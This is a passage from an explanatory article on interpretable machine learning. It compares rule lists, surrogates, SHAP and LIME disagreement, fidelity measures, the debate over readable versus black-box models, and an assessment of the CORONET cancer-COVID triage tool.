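Decision lists have no overlap and complete cover by design, so they are perfectly unambiguous by MUSE's measures. Yet they led to the fewest correct answers and took the longest to use, so unambiguity in this sense does not make an explanation easy to use. A likely reason, given in the 2017 paper, is that to understand one rule in a list, a reader also has to consider all the rules before it.

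The study was small, however. If the 33 participants were divided equally, each group gave 55 answers, and the gap between MUSE and decision lists was about six answers. The methods also produced rules of different lengths, so the order of the rules may not account for the whole difference. In the customised test, the researchers chose the relevant features for each question, whereas a doctor would have to choose them herself.

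The researchers marked the answers against the explanation, not the neural network, so someone who applied a wrong rule correctly would get full marks.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had planned a similar test against LIME, but early participants found the questions almost impossible to answer with LIME because it does not show where each local explanation applies. Instead, 12 people saw both kinds of explanation, and all 12 said they would rather use MUSE for such questions. The questions favoured MUSE because they concerned whole groups of patients, and LIME explains one prediction at a time.

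### Harmless and contradictory overlap

MUSE's overlap count treats patients A and D alike, although only D has contradictory rules. Developers can count overlaps within a label separately from overlaps between labels, according to a catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German research centre for AI. Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model*, applied the MUSE criteria to rules for the card game bridge. They considered overlaps harmless because all their rules led to the same decision, to bid. They thought that finding any remaining ambiguity would require more sophisticated measures.

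Some ambiguity remains about what would change the label. Suppose treatment raises patient A's albumin to 35. Rule 2 no longer applies, but rule 1 does, so A is still labelled high-risk. A doctor who had seen only rule 2 would wrongly expect the label to change. Developers could avoid the overlap by limiting rule 2 to patients under 60, but that would make the rule longer and hide the fact that low albumin is enough for a high-risk label at any age.

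Contradictory rules can also mislead a doctor about a patient who meets only one of them. Patient C meets only rule 3, so C seems to be low risk because of being under 60 with oxygen of 95 or over. But patient D fits the same description and gets the opposite label.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, set a stricter standard for a reason. It must be logically correct, and it must contain nothing unnecessary. For a patient with values *v* and a model κ that gives the label *c*, a set of features *X* is a correct reason if

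$$\forall x:\;\Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\Bigr]\rightarrow \kappa(x)=c$$

Everyone with the same values for those features must get the same label. If we treat the three rules, with their tie-break and default, as a model, C's age and albumin are such a reason. Anyone under 60 with albumin of at least 30 is at low risk, either through rule 3 or by default. Oxygen never affects the label, although rule 3 includes it, and none of the rules gives the correct reason. MUSE's overlap count does not include C.

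*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows that a person can read a correct reason directly off rules that test for exact values if no two rules contradict each other and no condition is redundant. But finding a minimal reason from a decision list is NP-hard. Though that result concerns how the difficulty grows with the length of the list, it fits the slow answers in the MUSE study, where participants had to work out which conditions would make a label certain.

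Siala and colleagues then used a logic solver to look for contradictions in rule sets from two existing programs. In the rule sets from Orange, a data-mining package, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different labels could apply to the same case, on average. For Boomer, the average was 99%. Boomer's rules overlap deliberately, because it combines many of them to improve its accuracy, but a reader cannot treat any one rule as the reason for a prediction.

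They also tested anchors, which are if-then rules that almost guarantee a prediction. For each combination of three datasets and four models, they generated anchors for all the cases in a validation set. All 12 sets of anchors contained contradictions, and the share of contradictory pairs ranged from 0.25% to 9.4%. For one model of bad loans, 260 anchors contained 384 contradictory pairs. Anchors can conflict because they allow exceptions. The model gives each applicant only one output, so if two anchors predict different outputs for the same applicant, at least one is wrong.

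The solver looks for any possible case that meets both rules, whereas MUSE counts only cases in the data. If patient D were not in the example, MUSE would find no contradiction, but the next patient like D would still meet rules 2 and 3. Methods that find rules true of every recorded case have the same weakness. The solver, by contrast, may report a conflict over a combination of values that no real patient has.

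### Local rules that contradict each other

Many methods generate a separate rule for each case by studying how the model behaves nearby. Each rule may be accurate near its own case but also apply to cases further away. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, measure the contradictions that result. They count two rules as contradictory near a case if the rules give different labels and

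$$\frac{|(C_i\cap C_j)\cap N_k(i)|}{|(C_i\cup C_j)\cap N_k(i)|}\geq\tau$$

Here *C<sub>i</sub>* and *C<sub>j</sub>* are the cases that the two rules cover, and *N<sub>k</sub>*(*i*) contains the *k* cases most similar to case *i*. The fraction is the number of nearby cases that both rules cover, divided by the number that at least one covers. Bobek and Mozolewski set τ at 0.01, so an overlap of 1% is enough. Their full score gives more weight to contradictions between rules that overlap more and use the same features.

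Adding a condition to the rule that is too general can repair a contradiction, provided that the rule still covers the case it was meant to explain. In the worked example, adding "albumin is 30 or over" to rule 3 would stop it from contradicting rule 2 over D, and rule 3 would still cover C.

On six standard datasets, including one on German credit applicants, this repair lowered the contradiction score by an average of 10.6%. The rules' accuracy hardly changed, but Bobek and Mozolewski measured it against the true labels, not the black box's outputs. The results therefore do not show that the repaired rules described the model as well as the original ones did.

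The repair had a much larger effect on a model that recognises what a coal-cutting machine is doing. There, the researchers added rules written by experts and changed only the generated rules that contradicted them. The contradiction score fell by 69%, and a measure of accuracy rose by 15%. The repaired rules may be a better guide to the machine, but if the model really did depart from what the experts believed, the repair could hide this from them.

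### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods may also give different explanations of the same output. Neely and colleagues showed in 2021 that several popular methods often rank features differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and studied how practitioners deal with it.

They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations. One participant described two explanations of a refused loan. A bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

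The participants did not compare the sizes of the bars. Nearly all of them (24) considered LIME's weights and SHAP's values not directly comparable. They compared the most important features, their order and their direction, and Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

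Suppose SHAP's top three features for a patient are albumin, age and oxygen, in that order, and LIME's are albumin, oxygen and urea. Two of the three features, albumin and oxygen, appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only albumin has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. If albumin has the same sign in both explanations but oxygen raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other, sign agreement is also 1/3.

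The researchers applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models for tabular, text and image data. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Random sampling was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilised.

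Feature agreement was somewhat higher on these data, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two lists must therefore share at least three features, so agreement could not fall below 60%. Disagreement tended to be greater on the German credit data, which have 20 features. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank for less than a tenth of the top 11 words.

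LIME and SHAP agreed much better on images divided into large segments, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). Two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. How much explanations disagree therefore depends partly on how finely they divide the input.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67% of the times it was an option and the least popular method 7% of the time. In about a third of cases, they gave general reasons such as a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which favours plausible explanations over accurate ones.

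Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, and 36% described no way to resolve them. Only 14% suggested measuring something else, such as fidelity.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) propose training models partly for agreement between explanation methods, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This might spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

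### Can both explanations be true?

Two explanations can differ without either being wrong if they measure different things. Suppose a model's risk score depends only on body temperature *T*, and equals 10(*T* − 37)². A patient with a temperature of 35 scores 40, while everyone in the comparison group has a temperature of 37 and scores 0. SHAP gives temperature a contribution of +40, because temperature accounts for the whole difference between the patient's score and the group's average. A gradient method, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change, gives −40 per degree, because warming the patient slightly would lower the score.

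One chart would show temperature raising the risk and the other would show it lowering the risk, and both would be correct. A clinician who saw only two bars labelled "importance" could not know this. Developers could prevent the confusion by stating the question each chart answers, such as "Why is this patient's score above average?" or "What would happen if the temperature rose slightly?"

This defence also weakens one of the complaints in the interviews. The data scientists accepted that values from different methods were not comparable, but still expected the methods to rank features in the same order. If the values measure different things, the rankings based on them need not agree.

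But the defence does not work for rules 2 and 3 in the MUSE example. Both rules answer the question of which label the black box gives patient D, and the black box gives only one. The defence also does not excuse differences that come from technical settings. Bobek and Mozolewski point out that equally reasonable choices of neighbourhood can produce different local rules for the same case. A loan applicant who asks why they were refused is asking the same question even if the developer chooses a larger neighbourhood.

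The two methods might conflict over the bankruptcy because they compared the applicant with different people, or because one of them described the model badly. The lender could answer a narrower question by running the model again without the bankruptcy, leaving everything else unchanged, to see whether the score rises, falls or stays the same. An explanation that implied a different result would be wrong about this applicant.

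Even a precise question may have more than one correct answer. Patient A's age and albumin are each enough for a high-risk label, so an explanation that gives only one of them is unambiguous but incomplete. Showing the doctor both, with a note that either is enough, would violate the single-reason requirement but give the doctor a better idea of what would change the label.

### Equally accurate models

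Models that predict equally well may produce the same output for different reasons. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, if the results of two blood tests almost always rise and fall together, one model may use the first test and another the second. Their accuracy will be nearly the same, but the explanation a patient receives will depend on which model the hospital uses.

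The bridge study by Ventos and colleagues contains a real example, although they did not set out to study the effect. A player has to decide whether to bid or pass after an opponent opens four spades and the player's partner doubles. Experts extracted five rules from a decision tree, and these gave the same decision as computer simulations for 90.6% of 961 hands. A program also learned a set of rules directly, and these matched the simulations for 89.7%, or about nine fewer hands.

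Both sets of rules recommend a bid for a hand with 14 high-card points, one spade, and five, four and three cards in the other suits. In the program's set, the reason is that the hand has at least 14 points. In the experts' set, 14 points are not enough by themselves, and the reason is the combination of one spade, this distribution of suits and a total of 6 to 15 points.

The difference affects other hands. A player who again had 14 points, but with two spades and five, three and three cards in the other suits, would still bid under the program's rules but pass under the experts' rules. The two sets of rules are more alike than independently developed models might be, because the program used concepts from the experts' rules.

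Each reason is true of its own set of rules, so the two explanations do not contradict each other as descriptions of models. They conflict only if a player takes them as reasons why the hand deserves a bid. Similarly, if a hospital replaces its model with an equally accurate one, a patient could get the same recommendation with a different reason, although nothing about the patient has changed.

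## Fidelity and the conflicts between the criteria

A surrogate and a black box can use different features even when they give the same output for every recorded patient, just as two equally accurate models can. An explanation based on such a surrogate may be false about the black box even if it is clear and looks useful.

### The ward example

A hypothetical hospital has two wards, North and South. A black box labels everyone in North as high-risk and everyone in South as low-risk, regardless of age. When the developers collect their data, every patient over 60 happens to be in North and everyone else is in South. They fit a surrogate that labels patients over 60 as high-risk and all others as low-risk.

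| Patient | Age | Ward | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 74 | North | High | High |
| G | 41 | South | Low | Low |
| F, after a move | 74 | South | Low | High |

The surrogate agrees with the model on all the recorded data. It also seems to meet all four criteria. A doctor can read either of its rules without the other, apply them to any patient, and find that exactly one rule covers each patient. She would also want to know a patient's age when deciding on treatment.

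Then a nurse moves patient F to South to free a bed. The black box now labels him low-risk, although his health has not changed. A doctor who trusted the surrogate would not have expected that moving a patient could lower his risk score.

Murdoch and colleagues list descriptive accuracy and relevance as separate requirements, although one might object that a false explanation gives no insight and so cannot be relevant. Keeping them separate is practical because a doctor can judge whether age is useful to her but cannot tell from the screen whether the model uses it.

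### What agreement measures

Lakkaraju and Bastani, in *How do I fool you?*, define the fidelity of an explanation *E* to a black box *B* as

$$\text{fidelity}(E)=1-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[\ell(E(x),B(x))\bigr]$$

For labels, the loss ℓ is 0 if the black box and the surrogate agree and 1 if they differ, so fidelity is the share of cases on which they agree. Fidelity therefore depends on the distribution *p* that the cases come from. If the hospital has 200 patients and staff move ten of those over 60 to South, fidelity falls from 100% to 95%, though neither the black box nor the surrogate has changed.

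Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point with two features that always have the same value. The black box uses one and the explanation uses the other, so fidelity is perfect even though the explanation uses the wrong feature. More data of the same kind would not expose the error.

The features need not match perfectly. Suppose users would object to a model that uses race. The proof in *How do I fool you?* shows that an explanation *E*₊ that leaves race out can still have high fidelity to a model that uses it:

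$$L(E_+,B)\leq L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

*L* is the rate of disagreement, and *E* is the best explanation that may use any feature. ε<sub>R</sub> is how often the black box disagrees with the best substitute model that avoids race, and ε<sub>A</sub> is the extra disagreement from keeping race out of the explanation of that substitute. If *E* disagrees with the black box in 1% of cases, ε<sub>R</sub> is 2% and ε<sub>A</sub> is 1%, the explanation without race disagrees with the black box in at most 1 + (2 × 2) + 1 = 6% of cases.

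To find out whether such explanations mislead people, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender, which law students had unanimously said it should not use, and ignored previous time in jail and missed court dates, which the students most wanted it to use. This "black box" was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants. They showed 41 law students either the model or one of three surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

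| What participants saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is very large given that the surrogates differed in fidelity by less than two points. The researchers had also warned participants that the explanations showed only correlations. Six other students could ask for explanations broken down by features such as race and gender, and only one trusted the model.

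A surrogate can hide a feature that the model uses, and it can also include one that the model does not use. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

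Even small disagreements between a surrogate and a model may matter. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates closely matched the network's outputs but missed the part of its behaviour that made it worth using. They predicted the real outcomes less well than the network did, and in some cases less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

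### Testing the reasons

A developer can test the surrogate in the ward example by running the black box twice for patient F, changing only the ward. The label changes, so the black box uses the ward. Changing only his age does not change the label. Such tests are harder with hundreds of correlated features, because the developer has to choose which ones to change together.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes a similar check on a model that predicts acute kidney injury. Its developers set the weights of individual variables to zero and watched how the predictions changed. Grote considers this useful but thinks it cannot guarantee that the model will keep working, because there are so many variables.

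Image heat maps can be tested without knowing the true reasons for a network's output. Grote reports that Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for a trained network with those for an untrained network with random weights. They also compared the maps for networks trained on correct labels with those for networks trained on shuffled labels. The maps often stayed the same. A map that looks the same for a network that has learned nothing can't be showing what the trained network learned. Other researchers later repeated the finding with models for medical diagnosis.

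In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) try to measure descriptive accuracy by repetition. They draw 200 random samples from a dataset, train a model on each, and rank the features by importance each time. Stability is how similar the rankings are. "Trueness" is the chance of getting the correct top three features. Nobody knows which three are correct, so they calculate an upper limit on trueness. If the most common top three appears in 60% of the rankings, no other top three can appear more often, so the method finds the correct one at most 60% of the time.

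These measures can show that a method is unreliable, but not that it is faithful. A method that always ranked age first would get a perfect stability score in the ward example. The rankings also come from different models, so a faithful method could look unstable because the models differ.

### Meeting one criterion without another

A design can satisfy one of the four criteria and fail another. For example, suppose a laboratory runs two tests for the same infection, and a model flags a sample for retesting if exactly one test is positive. Anyone can simulate this rule, but neither test can be interpreted on its own. A positive first test leads to a flag if the second is negative and prevents one if the second is positive.

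No additive score can reproduce the rule. If *s*(*a*, *b*) is the sum of a contribution from each test, then

$$s(1,0)+s(0,1)=s(0,0)+s(1,1)$$

where 1 means positive and 0 means negative. To flag only the samples on the left, both of their scores would have to be above some threshold and both scores on the right at or below it. The two sums could not then be equal. An additive explanation must therefore be wrong about at least one of the four combinations. If all four are equally common, its fidelity cannot exceed 75%, so making this explanation modular makes it less faithful.

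An additive model with 40 curves has the reverse problem. A doctor can understand the age curve without the other 39, but to predict a patient's score she would have to read 40 values off the graphs and add them up. Separate parts may also be hard to read. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that the surfaces additive models learn for pairs of features often have irregular contours and sharp local jumps, so nobody can meaningfully check them against medical knowledge.

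A rule can be unambiguous but irrelevant to its reader. "If field K7 equals 3, the risk is high; otherwise it is low" gives exactly one reason for each patient's prediction, but a clinician who does not know what K7 is learns nothing from it. A software engineer tracing a fault in the hospital's records might find the same rule helpful. If K7 equals 3 for patients who came from intensive care or arrived at night, translating "K7 equals 3" as "came from intensive care" would help the clinician but misdescribe the model for patients who arrived at night from elsewhere.

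Fidelity doesn't guarantee the other properties either. A printout of every tree in a random forest describes the model perfectly, but no doctor could use it.

### Common designs compared

The table below compares eight designs from the perspective of a doctor deciding about one patient. The relevance column would be different for an auditor or engineer. The first three designs are models that people can read directly, and their fidelity is complete only when the hospital uses them as the actual model. If developers instead fit one of them to a black box as a surrogate, they have to measure its fidelity.

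| Design | Modularity | Relevance | Simulatability | Unambiguity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | Yes: each finding adds a fixed number of points | Partly: shows what raised the score, but not what to treat | Yes, if short: she can add the points by hand | Yes: each patient has one set of points | Complete: the score is the model |
| Rule list | Partly: later rules assume that earlier ones did not apply | Yes, if the conditions are familiar findings | Yes, if short: she stops at the first rule that fits | Yes: only one rule decides | Complete: the list is the model |
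| Additive model | Yes, without pairwise terms: one curve per feature | Partly: she may need only a few of the curves | No, with dozens of curves: too many values to add | Yes: each curve gives one contribution | Complete: the curves are the model |
| SHAP bars | Partly: a bar's size can depend on other features | Partly: shows what counted for this patient, but not what to do | No: the bars do not give another patient's score | Partly: one set of bars per patient, but no rule for groups | Partial: the bars add up to the output but hide interactions |
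| Image heat map | Partly: she can inspect one region, but its effect may depend on others | Partly: shows where to look, but not what to see there | No: does not show how the model uses a region | No: different labels can have similar maps | Doubtful: some maps barely change when the network is untrained |
| Counterfactual | Partly: the listed changes may work only together | Yes, if the changes are possible and safe | No: covers changes to one patient | No: several different changes may reverse the output | High but narrow: running the model can confirm it |
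| Similar cases | Partly: she can read each case, but not its influence | Partly: may help with a diagnosis, less in an emergency | Partly: helps only with patients close to those shown | No: does not show which similarity counts | Varies: high only if the model works by comparing cases |
| Written rationale | Partly: a sentence may match no separate step in the model | Yes: can answer the doctor's own question | Little: people's predictions hardly improved in tests | Partly: the wording may not show where the reason applies | Unknown: the text can be sensible but untrue of the model |

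The entry for unambiguity in heat maps comes from an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The map showing why a photograph might contain a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map showing why it might contain a flute. Developers who show only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

Readable models do best on fidelity, but post hoc tools are easier to fit to a user's question. Sokol and Vogt (2023) note in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that a post hoc tool can produce whatever type of explanation the user needs, because it works independently of the model. With a model that needs no separate explanation, which they call "ante-hoc", the developer has less choice because the explanation comes from the model's own structure.

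### Readable models or post hoc explanations

Rudin argues that hospitals and courts should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasons that if an explanation reproduced everything the black box computes, it could replace the black box, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Users cannot trust an explanation that agrees with the black box only 90% of the time, she argues, because it is wrong the other 10%.

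A doctor who sees both outputs can notice when a surrogate disagrees with the model about her patient. The ward example is more troubling because the outputs agree, so comparing them would not reveal that the reason is wrong.

Her other arguments concern how people use black boxes. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge may not know this, and even one who does has to combine the seriousness with the score somehow. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error in 130 inputs is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73%. With a short rule list, a judge could see which facts count and check them.

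Sokol and Vogt agree that surrogates are unsuitable for medicine because nobody can guarantee that they describe the model accurately. But they argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A decision tree can be transparent and still be too large to simulate. A linear model may have only a few weights, but they mean nothing to a doctor if the inputs are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another program has computed from the data.

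Readers can misunderstand small models too. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Andrew Bell and colleagues in which people were asked to name the most important feature in a decision tree. They tended to choose the feature at the top, which is not necessarily the most important. The tree was itself the model, so it was an accurate explanation, and the error came from how people read it.

Sokol and Vogt also reject the strict division between readable models and post hoc explanations. Counterfactuals are post hoc, but they can be true of the model. If the model predicts a low risk when a patient's albumin is raised to 36 and nothing else changes, then a counterfactual stating this is correct, even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model. This answers Rudin's claim that every explanation short of the full model must be wrong, but not her objection to surrogates.

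Sokol and Vogt therefore ask where an explanation gets its information. An algorithm can extract a short rule from a large tree after training by following one path through it, but the rule still comes from the model and uses its features. A surrogate's rules come from a separate model, as in the ward example. This distinction seems more useful than one based on when the explanation was produced. Their position paper does not test whether the extracted rules help doctors.

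A third group would stop asking for explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already use drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work, and that hospitals should judge models in the same way. Grote replies that a model's results transfer to new settings less reliably than a drug's. One system for detecting eye disease had outperformed specialists during training, but it could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Some models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays had relied on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders. A trial in one hospital might not reveal such problems, just as data from one day did not reveal the role of the ward.

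### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Part of the dispute is empirical, because a hospital has a reason to accept a black box if it predicts much better than a readable model. Murdoch and colleagues recommend readable models when the relationship in the data is fairly simple, and post hoc methods when only a complicated model predicts well enough. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She cites a three-rule model, based on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models and correcting the data produced larger gains.

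The broadest evidence comes from *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), which reviewed 143 papers with results on 430 datasets. Neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases and more features, but their advantage shrank over time. For AUC, 97% of the variation that the recorded factors did not explain was between papers rather than between datasets in the same paper. Which model did better may therefore have depended largely on how each team built its models.

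The review is a limited test of current black boxes. Its search ended in November 2024, and it classed datasets as "large" from 2,800 cases and networks from only 150 parameters. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, are also generally stronger competitors than neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

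Readable models have also done well against boosted trees. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compared models on a collection of datasets with numerical outcomes. The explainable boosting machine, which, like the pneumonia model, is an additive model with pairwise terms, had a better average rank than XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Average rank does not show how large the differences were, and the paper still refers to a general gap between readable models and black boxes.

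*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence against such a trade-off, but notes that its comparison focused on additive models. The Microscope paper's own comparison covers 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and includes no black boxes. For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best. For yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently ahead. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a short decision tree will predict as well as an additive model just because people call both readable.

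Some results still favour more complex models. In *XNNTab* (2025), a new neural network predicted better than existing readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. The researchers designed the network themselves and present it as interpretable, so the result is weak evidence that accuracy requires a black box.

Among readable models, too, the ones that are easier to check can be less accurate. Koike replaces the irregular surfaces for pairs of features with smooth, single-peaked ones that are easier to check. On six datasets, the simpler model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairwise surfaces. But its accuracy depended on how many components it had, so a doctor who wanted fewer graphs to inspect would get worse predictions.

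The argument for readable models is weaker for images, where a single pixel means nothing to a doctor and deep learning has brought large gains. Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible there and prefers neural networks with some readable components. His example is a network by Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues that compares mammograms with earlier cases, as radiologists do. The network uses the cases it shows to reach its result, but a radiologist still has to work out what it treats as similar.

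## The CORONET tool judged by the four criteria

CORONET's developers also had to choose between a readable model, lasso regression, and a black box, a random forest. Lasso regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and drops features that contribute little. The random forest predicted slightly better, so they used it and added charts to explain its output. Wysocki and colleagues, several of whom had helped to build the tool, later assessed these charts against the four criteria and tried them out with 23 health professionals.

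### From blood tests to a recommendation

*Establishment of CORONET, COVID-19 Risk in Oncology Evaluation Tool* (Lee, Wysocki and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built the model from the records of 920 patients with active cancer and COVID-19, mostly in high-income countries. They scored each patient's outcome: 0 for discharge within 24 hours, 1 for a longer stay without oxygen, 2 for a stay with oxygen and 3 for death from COVID-19. The forest estimates a new patient's score on this scale, so 1.5 is an expected severity, not a probability.

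The forest uses ten features. The most influential is NEWS2, a standard British score that combines vital signs such as breathing rate and oxygen level. It moves CORONET's result up or down by 0.29 points on average. C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation, moves it by 0.19 and albumin by 0.14. The other seven features, which each move it by less than 0.1, are age, platelets, neutrophils and lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell), their ratio, the number of other illnesses, and performance status, which rates how well a patient manages everyday activities.

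To turn scores into advice, Lee and colleagues looked for the admission threshold that gave the highest value of

$$0.75\times\text{sensitivity}+0.25\times\text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of admitted patients for whom the tool recommends admission, and specificity is the share of discharged patients for whom it recommends discharge. The developers weighted sensitivity three times as heavily as specificity because they thought it safer to admit too many patients than too few, which produced the threshold of 1.0. For severe illness, they weighted specificity twice as heavily as sensitivity because doctors would use that result to discuss the chance of death with families. This produced a threshold of 2.3.

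When the model scored each of the 920 patients after training on the others, the 1.0 threshold gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 56%. At these rates, the tool would have recommended discharging about 200 patients, of whom 28, or about one in seven, needed oxygen or died. In a separate group of 282 patients, specificity fell to 31%, so the tool recommended admitting more than two-thirds of the people whom hospitals had sent home.

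A clinician sees none of these percentages on the screen. But the scatter plot shows some of the errors, because the colour of each dot gives an earlier patient's outcome, and a few dots for patients who died are below the admission threshold.

### Modularity

Wysocki and colleagues consider the output modular because its three parts are separate on the screen and a clinician can interpret each bar on its own. They give the example of a bar showing that albumin contributed little to a recommendation to admit.

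That reading is correct for the patient on the screen, but Murdoch and colleagues' definition concerns the model. Each tree in the forest can make up to six tests in a row, so the effect of albumin may depend on NEWS2, CRP and age. A clinician who concluded from one chart that albumin hardly matters to CORONET could be wrong about her next patient, as with the bars for diabetes in the earlier SHAP example.

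The neutrophil count, the lymphocyte count and their ratio are even more closely related. Suppose a patient has 6 billion neutrophils and 1 billion lymphocytes per litre of blood, a ratio of 6. If the lymphocyte count falls to 0.5 billion, the ratio rises to 12. This one blood result changes two features and may change both their bars. To see how much the lymphocyte count matters, the clinician would also have to consider the ratio's bar, which reflects the neutrophils too. A single bar for all three features would be easier to interpret.

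Interactions may not matter much in this forest. Lasso regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, had a mean squared error of 0.807, compared with 0.801 for the forest. Interactions and curved relationships together therefore added little accuracy, though the forest may still rely on them for particular patients. Developers can check by plotting the length of each patient's albumin bar against their albumin level. If patients with the same level have bars of nearly the same length, reading the bars one at a time is fairly safe. Lee and colleagues made such plots, called dependency plots, and found that the relationships made clinical sense but were not straight lines.

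The display is therefore modular, while the model behind it is not.

### Relevance

The argument for relevance is that the bars show clinicians which characteristics were critical, the scatter plot shows where the patient falls among earlier patients, and the coloured bar shows how severe the outcome is likely to be. These help a clinician judge how ill COVID-19 will make her patient. But the decision to admit depends on more than COVID-19, because a person with cancer may need to stay in hospital for another infection or a complication of treatment.

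Recent chemotherapy can be a reason to admit someone whose COVID-19 is mild, but it is not one of the model's ten features, because adding it did not improve the predictions. The chart therefore has no bar for chemotherapy, and even a chart that described the model perfectly would not have one. Clinicians can learn of the omission only by noticing that the bar is missing.

In the written comments that Wysocki and colleagues published with their study, one participant asked the developers to take active chemotherapy and immunotherapy into account, since these patients may need intravenous antibiotics and monitoring whatever their COVID-19 score. Another wanted the tool to separate high-risk illnesses such as chronic lung disease from lower-risk ones such as diabetes, whereas CORONET only counts how many of these illnesses a patient has.

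Of the 23 participants, 22 agreed that it was important to know how certain the model was, and 20 said the same about the contributing features. CORONET gives no measure of uncertainty, but Wysocki and colleagues argue that clinicians can use the score and its threshold as a substitute. This seems doubtful, because a score of 1.5 could come from a forest in which every tree predicts about 1.5, or from one in which half the trees predict 0 and half predict 3. The clinician would see the same point on the coloured bar in both cases, even though the trees disagree widely in the second.

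Relevance also varied with the user's experience. Participants who rated their knowledge of these patients lower tended to find the tool more helpful when they had only the score. An experienced oncologist may already know everything on the chart.

CORONET's explanation is relevant to estimating the severity of COVID-19, but only partly relevant to the admission decision that Wysocki and colleagues had in mind.

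### Simulatability

The verdict on simulatability is easier to defend, because the original definition requires following a patient through the whole forest, which no clinician could do. Nobody tested the weaker version of the criterion, because the participants never had to estimate a score for a new patient. However, one participant who had tried the online tool commented that NEWS seemed to have the biggest effect on the score, which agrees with the average contributions that Lee and colleagues calculated. A user who enters different values and watches the score change can evidently learn something about the model's general behaviour that one patient's chart does not show. Participants could not do this while answering, because the experiment used static images.

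The forest and lasso regression differ little in accuracy. Both have a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 0.9 points, on a scale of only three points. The developers could therefore have considered the simpler lasso model. A clinician could not multiply ten features by their lasso weights in her head, but the developers could have tried rounding the weights to make a points score that she could add up on paper.

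CORONET's developers had reasons to prefer the random forest, which coped better with correlated features. A small average difference between models can also hide larger differences near the admission threshold, where errors matter most. Still, the published averages give little reason to think CORONET had to be a black box to predict as well as it does.

### Unambiguity

Wysocki and colleagues say that CORONET lacks unambiguity because its explanations are local and do not show how the model behaves with other inputs. This verdict concerns cover but not overlap, the other measure in MUSE. Wysocki and colleagues do not report any patient for whom the tool gave two conflicting reasons, and the screen shows only one set of bars for each patient.

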